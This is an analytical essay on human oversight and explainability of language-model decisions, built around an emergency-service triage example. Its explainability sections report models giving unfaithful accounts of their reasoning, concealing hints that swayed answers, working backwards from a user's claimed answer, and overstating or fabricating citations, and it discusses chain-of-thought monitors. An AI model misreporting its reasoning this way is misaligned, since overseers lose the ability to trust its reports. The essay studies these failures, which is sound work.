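Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

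Graders scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The second average includes three cases in which the advice was correct. If the scores on those cases were unaffected, the difference on the three cases with planted errors was about 28 points.

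However, the control group received correct advice, so part of the difference may come from losing good help. A study of 223 health professionals does have a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with help from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

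In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the study does not prove that the citations caused the difference. The result is still a good reason to be careful about adding a persuasive explanation to each "non-urgent" label.

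The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work through 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30%. Among those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top.

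The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those without help. But GPT-4 was also right most often in that format. The advantage over the other formats disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

Experience helps in some studies more than in others. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports with AI estimates of cancer risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system:

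| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The residents recommended next steps and Dratsch's radiologists rated images, so the rows are not directly comparable. The results probably differ because of how the errors looked. The residents' wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced residents had almost no confidence in them. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the system. The emergency service is more like Dratsch's experiment, because its dispatchers see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong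 one.

Showing the model's label later can also reduce the bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The emergency service could hide the model's label until the dispatcher has chosen their own. This would make the dispatcher's judgement more independent, but the model would then save hardly any time.

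Studies closer to ordinary work are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses, and cardiologists overseeing the model caught most hallucinations. But the 6.5% would not include hallucinations that no cardiologist noticed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between notes written by physicians who had the chatbot's help and notes written by physicians who did not. This suggests that physicians with the chatbot were not copying its output, but the trial did not include planted errors to test whether they would catch them.

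### Can oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight lets an agency adopt a doubtful system and, when it fails, blame the employee who approved the output. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system.

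Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed about 44% of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part, which supports the first part of his argument.

European and international regulators accept much of this criticism but still want human oversight. The EDPS (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, states that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system. Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires more than oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other requirements, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness.

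Another reply is that imperfect review still prevents harm. In the CORA study, physicians kept their own correct answer in about 65% of the cases where the system contradicted it. Removing a reviewer who catches about two in three errors would make the emergency service more dangerous.

That reply is right about a system already in use, but it does not address Green's point about adopting one. A manager who would adopt the model only with human review first needs to know what share of its errors reviewers catch. The AI Act does not require anyone to measure this, which seems a serious gap.

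### Reviewing all 902 messages

If reviewers catch a share c of the two errors a day, 2 × (1 − c) remain:

| Catch rate | Errors found per day | Errors left per day | Errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 511 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 365 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 219 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 73 |

At 30 seconds a message, the reading takes 7.5 hours a day, or about 5.4 hours for each error found if the reviewer catches 70% of errors. At two minutes a message, it takes 30 hours, or about four full shifts. Even if the reviewer caught 90% of errors, the service would have about 830 times as many dangerous failures per hour as SIL 1 allows.

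Suppose traffic triples in a heatwave but reviewing time stays at 7.5 hours a day. Reviewers have ten seconds per message and six errors a day to find. If their catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 3.6 emergencies a day, six times as many as at normal traffic.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If they change 1% of the 900 correct labels to "urgent", nine ambulances a day go out needlessly. A second reviewer with the same 70% catch rate would reduce the remaining errors from 0.6 to 0.18 a day if the two made mistakes independently. The reduction would probably be smaller, because a vaguely worded message is hard for both.

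### Letting the model abstain

A system abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The share of cases it decides is its coverage. Operators can usually lower the error rate among those cases by accepting lower coverage.

In the emergency service, the software could sort the "non-urgent" messages by the model's probability of an emergency and send the highest ones to a dispatcher. This table uses invented but plausible numbers, and again assumes that the dispatcher catches 70% of errors:

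| Messages sent to a dispatcher | Coverage | Errors among them | Error rate of automatic decisions | Total errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.22% | 2.00 |
| 90 | 90% | 1.2 | 0.10% | 1.16 |
| 180 | 80% | 1.5 | 0.07% | 0.95 |
| 451 | 50% | 1.8 | 0.04% | 0.74 |
| 902 | 0% | 2.0 | none made | 0.60 |

Reading the first 90 messages brings the largest improvement. With only 180 to read, the dispatcher can also spend more time on each. If that raises the catch rate to 90%, 0.65 errors remain, almost as few as when the dispatcher reads all 902 with a 70% catch rate.

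Abstaining catches borderline errors but misses those where the model is confidently wrong, so it depends on a score that is higher for the missed emergencies. The confidence chatbots state in words is no use for this if they call nearly everything "high", as they did in the psychiatric triage test. The EDPS calls it a myth that automated systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, because most cannot accurately judge their own limits (summarised in Fox Rothschild, 2025).

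The main burden of human review is staff time, and a system's accuracy alone does not predict how much it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews a day.

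### Conformal methods

The operator can guess the threshold for abstaining or calculate one that comes with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides such a guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate.

The service first collects n past messages known to be emergencies, called the calibration cases. It runs the model on them and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest probability of an emergency that the model gives. A new message at or above the threshold gets an ambulance or a human reader, and the software treats only messages below it as non-urgent.

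If the new emergency resembles the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The software can miss it only if it lands in one of the k lowest places, so:

P(miss) ≤ k / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration cases and k = 5, the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 1,000. On average, the service would miss at most 0.5 emergencies a day, not counting any that the human readers overlook.

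The formula also shows how much data a strict target needs. The smallest possible k is 1, so a guarantee at the SIL 1 limit of one miss in 417,000 requires 416,999 past emergencies, more than 11 years' worth.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new cases and the calibration cases could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. A change in the mix of messages can break this assumption, just as it can invalidate a measured miss rate. A model update changes the scores, so the service has to rerun all the calibration cases. Errors in the recorded urgency also weaken the guarantee, and a service that never learned about some of its missed emergencies will have omitted the hardest ones from the calibration set.

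Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate. Suppose 10% of emergencies come from people writing in a second language, and the model misses 5% of those and none of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.5%, as guaranteed, but all the missed emergencies come from that one group. The service can calibrate separately for each group if it has enough cases from each.

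The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. If the model is poor at separating emergencies from other messages, the threshold will be so low that nearly every message goes to a person. Reviewing them takes a lot of staff time, but the volume shows that the model is not good enough for the job.

### Asking a second model

A second model could also label every message, and an ambulance would go out if either model chose "urgent". If the second model also missed 2% of emergencies, and its errors were independent of the first model's, the average number of missed emergencies would fall from two a day to 0.04. If it missed half of the emergencies that the first model missed, the two models together would still miss one a day.

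Language models tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, they would almost never all miss the same question. A few of the 160 may have a faulty answer key.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that errors were more correlated between the more accurate ones. In an extreme case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly known connection. Buying the second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

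These agreement rates come from questions with several wrong answers. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the emergency service needs to know how often the second model also misses the emergencies that the first one missed. The service can measure this only on real missed emergencies, which are the hardest cases for it to find.

Majority voting is a poor solution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The emergency service could make some use of this by sending an ambulance whenever any model chooses "urgent". But if each of the 15 models raised a false alarm on 1% of the 900 harmless messages, up to 135 ambulances a day would go out needlessly.

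A second opinion may work better as a warning to a person. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular tendency to share them. With a model's own mistakes, the traffic light would probably show green more often when it should be red.

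### Conventional rules and safe states

A conventional program can limit what happens whatever the model's output. The prompt might contain the instruction "never label chest pain non-urgent", but Dai and colleagues point out that prompts are not enforceable constraints. Ordinary code can enforce the same rule whenever the words "chest pain" appear. However, it misses patients who describe the pain as "an elephant sitting on my ribs", and it also applies to people who write that their chest pain went away last year.

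Limits on permitted actions work without any understanding of the message. The software could have permission to send an ambulance but not to close a case. A benefits office could let a model approve claims but leave every refusal to a clerk. A weekly cap on automatic debt notices would not have corrected the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it could have limited how many people were sent false debts before somebody investigated. Such limits slow the service and take some staff time, and wrong actions within them still go through.

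Engineers also design systems to enter a safe state when something goes wrong, such as a timeout, an invalid output or a reading outside the permitted range. In a safe state, the equipment can do little or no harm, as when a boiler's burner is off.

The emergency service has no equally simple safe state. If it switches the model off, 1,000 people a day still need an answer. The best fallback is a person who reads every message, including any the model failed to label. At two minutes each, the messages take an average of 83 minutes of work per hour, so at least two dispatchers must always be available, and more at busy times. They also need regular practice without the model, for the reason Bainbridge gave.

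Dai and colleagues recommend linking each safety requirement to a measurable signal, a response agreed in advance, and a named person who takes charge. In the emergency service, the signal could be 20 messages waiting for review, the response a call to an extra dispatcher, and the person in charge the shift supervisor.

### Every case, a sample or only the uncertain ones

At 30 seconds a message and a catch rate of 70%, and with the same invented numbers for abstaining, the options for human review compare as follows:

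| What the dispatcher reads | Messages per day | Time per day | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "non-urgent" message | 902 | 7.5 hours | 0.60 |
| A random 10% | 90 | 45 minutes | 1.86 |
| The 180 most uncertain | 180 | 1.5 hours | 0.95 |
| The 180 most uncertain and a random 5% of the rest | 216 | 1.8 hours | 0.93 |

Reviewing a random sample prevents few errors, but it gives a fair estimate of how many the model makes. In a year, the 10% sample would contain about 73 missed emergencies, and the dispatcher would find 51 of them. A service that reads only uncertain cases never sees the model's confident mistakes and could wrongly conclude that there are none.

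Reviewing a random 5% of the rest as well would take about 18 minutes a day. It would uncover only about six confident mistakes a year, but the threshold cannot catch these. The service could also mix old emergencies with known outcomes into the dispatcher's queue. This would measure the catch rate directly and let the dispatcher see emergencies more often, but the software would have to prevent ambulances from being sent to test messages.

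When a delay does little harm, an organisation has little excuse not to review every adverse decision. In the emergency service, where a delay can lead to deaths, the dispatcher should first read the messages most likely to report an emergency, however many the service decides to review.

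## Whether a language model's decision can be explained

A dispatcher who overrules a "non-urgent" label knows that the model was wrong but not why, and the reason determines what to fix. If the model overlooked the caller's mention of a dropped cup, it may also miss a weak hand when other callers describe one in everyday words. If a relative's calming remark led the model to label a borderline case "non-urgent", lowering the threshold for "urgent" would help more.

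### Why the weights explain nothing by themselves

If the emergency service runs a model whose weights it can download, an engineer can inspect and repeat every calculation behind the label. But there are billions of these calculations, and none of them corresponds to a reason such as "no injury mentioned".

Single neurons are not much easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains that one neuron typically performs many unrelated functions, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A neuron that responds to the father's message might respond equally strongly to a recipe.

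Researchers have therefore developed other methods, which need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | An account in the model's own words | The model's text |
| Input attribution | A number for each word or phrase | Many runs, ideally with probabilities |
| Counterfactuals | A change to the input that changes the output | A few runs |
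| Cited sources | Documents that should support the output | The documents |
| Attribution graphs | A diagram of steps inside the model | The weights |

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The team found that the model had instead combined the results of two paths, one that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5.

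The model's explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it is not faithful, meaning it does not describe how the model added the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the way the model adds.

Experts can't solve this by judging how good an explanation sounds. In *TRIAGE* (2026), two clinicians rated the reasoning that models wrote about patients' risks. Their ratings did not match the models' prediction scores, which were 49.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.1 and 59.0 for the much smaller TRIAGE model.

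A test of faithfulness has to change something and observe the result. If the model's explanation is that the dropped cup decided the label, removing that detail should affect the label. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This is fair, but consistency is still useful to a service that wants to know which other callers are at risk.

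### Reasons that the model writes itself

The easiest method is to ask the model to explain its decision. If the model gives the label first, a reason it writes afterwards cannot have influenced that label. If it writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call chain-of-thought, it calculates the label from a text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the label, though it may not.

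Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, investigated this by paraphrasing the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the answer changed. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they also compared answers given with and without reasoning, and replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. In the emergency service, a tester could change "strange speech suggests a stroke" to "strange speech suggests tiredness". If the label stayed "urgent", that sentence probably had little effect on it.

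The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

Hint experiments instead add an influence that the researchers already know about. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased their prompts, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The bias changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which providers train to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of fuller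 disclosure.

Young then ran a larger experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint:

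| Hint | Share of influenced answers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely changed an answer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Young found no strong relationship between disclosure and model size.

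Disclosure rates depend on the hint and the judge as well as on the model, so the higher rates in 2026 do not show that models became more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the 2025 experiment and 74.8% in the 2026 one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the hosted model. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

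The baseline is also a problem because each model answered each question only once without a hint. A borderline answer might have changed on a second try even without the hint, and in that case leaving the hint out of the reasoning would be correct.

The least encouraging result is that an operator who reads only the final answer would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained some acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

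The professor hint resembles remarks that callers write, such as "my doctor thinks it's nothing". If the models behaved similarly in the emergency service, such a remark could change a label and go unmentioned in almost half of the cases.

Written reasoning can still help a person or program catch bad outputs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that this needs separate evidence, because reasoning can be faithful without helping a monitor, and can help a monitor without being faithful. In one of its case studies, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as a monitor that also had the reasoning. A service that uses such a monitor should make the same comparison.

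### The case for asking the model anyway

Hint experiments show that explanations leave things out, but an incomplete explanation may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

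(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model has some access to its own criteria that an outsider lacks.

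However, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one invented dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

An engineer who reads hundreds of explanations to learn what a model generally responds to can tolerate some misleading ones. But the father's family has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

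### Input attribution

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Many of them use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation among players in a game. SHAP, a widely used family of tools that Atakishiyev and colleagues mention in their survey, applies it to machine learning. For part i of an input with n parts:

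φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every group S of the other parts, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of parts in S. In the emergency service, v(S) is the probability of "urgent" when the message contains only the parts in S. The second bracket is the change in v when part i is added to S. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order of adding the parts counts equally.

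The father's message has two informative parts, the strange speech and the dropped cup. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Parts present | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Speech only | 40% |
| Cup only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

With two parts, both weights are ½:

φ(speech) = ½ (40 − 10) + ½ (60 − 20) = 35 points

φ(cup) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (60 − 40) = 15 points

The values add up to 50 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 60%.

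An exact calculation needs the probability for every combination of parts. Each part is either present or absent, so n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. The father's message has 12 words and needs 4,096 runs. A 50-word message needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take 36 million years at one run a second. In practice, software either runs a random sample of the combinations, which gives an estimate, or treats whole phrases as parts, which gives a coarser division.

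Testers can check the values by deleting the highest-scoring phrase and seeing whether the probability falls as predicted. But deletion can leave odd text, such as "My father's and he keeps dropping his cup", and the probability may change because of the broken grammar instead of the missing symptom. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on the kind of altered inputs used in the test. A customer of a hosted model can check the first condition but usually not the second.

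Shapley values also don't show when a combination of inputs affected the result. Together, the two symptoms raise the probability by 10 points more than their separate effects add up to, and the formula gives each symptom half of the extra. A doctor would want to know that the model responded to the combination. The values also don't show why a phrase mattered. A score of 35 for the speech could equally mean that the model linked the symptom to a possible stroke or that it reacted to the word "strange".

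### Changing one fact and running the model again

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome. The investigator edits one fact, runs the model again and compares the results. When the cup is removed from the father's message, the probability of "urgent" is 40%. Greedy decoding would then choose "non-urgent", so the cup changed the classification. If the rule were to dispatch an ambulance whenever the probability of "urgent" is 20% or more, an ambulance would be sent with or without the cup.

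An explanation of the decision therefore has to include the threshold as well as the model's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues' method can estimate an unwritten threshold from prompts and text responses alone, so it also works for a hosted model.

A counterfactual is easy to verify because anyone with access to the same model can repeat it, though a borderline case may need several runs. Choosing what to change is harder. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing a single factor misses the effects of combinations, and that inserting random words produces inputs nobody would send. They compared real records that differed in at most two features.

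Counterfactuals can also test the reasons a model gives. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to language models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient and gave its reasons, the researchers altered the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. If the reasons had been complete and faithful, every rejection should have become an acceptance.

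Depending on the system, only 26.6% to 65.0% of rejections were reversed when the patient's record was altered to match the explanation. Asking one of the systems to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80% of the altered records valid. When a rejection stands, the stated reason may still be true, and there may be other reasons that the explanation left out. That makes little difference to patients, who could make every change in the explanation and be rejected again.

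### Cited sources

A model can also support its output with references, such as a stroke guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a reference: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist.

A language model's citations can be fabricated or fail to support its claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also cites earlier tests of whether the linked page supports the claim. In one, the rate of support ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, with tasks drawn from real use, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

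A claim can have a supporting source and still go too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions that were stronger or broader than all the cited documents together justified. For each conclusion, one language-model agent collected supporting evidence from those documents and another searched them for qualifications and contradictions. A judge, also a language model, then scored the overstatement from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which the team regards as materially misleading, as a range over four sets of questions:

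| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The exact percentages depend on how the judge interpreted "materially", but the differences between systems are large. These systems wrote long research reports, which give more room for overstatement than a one-line reason for a label.

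An accurate citation shows that a source supports the claim, but not that the source led the model to make it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so most of those pages could have influenced its report only through search results or training data. When the software supplies the documents, an investigator can test a document's influence by removing it and running the model again.

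*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each against source documents. The check can catch an unsupported claim, but it does not explain how the model arrived at it, because it happens outside the model's own reasoning. The paper also cites a randomised experiment in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when these were presented as separate claims linked to guidelines. More trust is not always an improvement, since physicians in the CORA study often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one.

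### Tracing the steps inside the model

Attribution graphs come closest to showing how a model reached its output. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, which approximately reproduces the original's internal signals with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a symptom. For a particular prompt, software draws a graph from the input words through the active features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of each connection:

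contribution of s to t = activation of s × influence of s on t

A feature with an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.3 on the next feature contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to it. The software removes weak connections, and researchers group related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and describes each group in words.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

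One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances". The graph led from her symptoms to this answer through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, the main alternative diagnosis. This is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own account, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

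Graphs can also expose unfaithful reasoning. In another test, the prompt contained a difficult calculation and an answer the user claimed to have worked out. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did, and the published cases are successes the team selected, with fairly simple prompts. In one case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the team could not tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing two heart conditions.

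The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. The graph therefore can't show why the model used one phrase and neglected another, which may be what the investigator wants to know in the father's case. Making the graph also requires the model's weights, which an emergency service that rents its model doesn't have.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

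If explanations are this unreliable, one response is to avoid models that need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow directly, like a short list of rules or a points table. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to the model. People then have to trust both the model and the explanation.

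She also disputed that interpretable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well.

The evidence on language models supports the first argument. Models' explanations omit hints, and fixing the stated reasons often leaves the decision unchanged. The second argument is harder to apply, because Rudin made it mainly about structured data with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age. The emergency service receives free text, so a person or a program has to turn "keeps dropping his cup" into "weak hand" before a short list of rules can use it.

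An interpretable rule can still be wrong. Robodebt's income averaging could be explained in one sentence, and the scheme ran for three years anyway. But critics could identify the error, and the government eventually conceded it in court. If a language model had made the decisions, critics would first have had to work out what rule it was following.

### London's case for demonstrated reliability

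The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a system's accuracy should take priority over whether its decisions can be explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both, because experience and trials showed the effects. Convincing medical theories have also led to useless or harmful treatments. London concluded that demanding explanations can lead to avoidable deaths if it rules out a more accurate system, and that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved reliable.

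The studies of physicians support London's distrust of plausible explanations. His argument also requires that reliability be demonstrated. Aspirin will contain the same molecule next year, but a provider can replace a language model overnight, and earlier test results then no longer apply. By the rule of three, 300 emergencies without a miss are enough to show a miss rate below about 1%, but showing that a system meets SIL 1 would take 34 years of operation without a failure. A fixed version of a model can therefore meet London's standard for modest targets, but not for the strict targets that engineers set where failures can be fatal.

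*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* raises a different objection, that accuracy does not make a decision accountable. If a system wrongly excludes a patient from a trial, its accuracy on other patients does not help that patient, who needs to know what the decision was based on to contest it.

Which argument is stronger depends on what is at stake. Reliability should come first in dispatching, because a stroke patient needs an ambulance more than a faithful explanation of why none came. An explanation matters more when someone loses a benefit, because they can still get it back, but only by finding the mistake. Rudin would object to the model the emergency service uses now, and London would ask for evidence that the service doesn't have.

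### Letting the model extract facts and a rule decide

A compromise is to use the language model only to turn the text into a list of facts, and have an ordinary program apply a published rule to them. Noora Health's current system works this way, and the machinery-grading experiment led to the same recommendation.

Suppose the emergency service's rule says that a message is urgent if it reports both a speech problem and weakness in an arm or hand. The model extracts this from the father's message:

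| Condition | Value | Evidence in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Speech problem | Yes | "speech has gone strange" |
| Weak arm or hand | Unknown | None found |

The program needs another rule for "unknown". If it treats unknown as "no", the label is "non-urgent". If it treats unknown as "yes", or asks a dispatcher to call back, the father may still get help in time. Anyone reading the table can also see which condition failed and what would have changed the result. A doctor could object to the rule before the service used it, because one sudden sign of a stroke is normally enough to call an ambulance.

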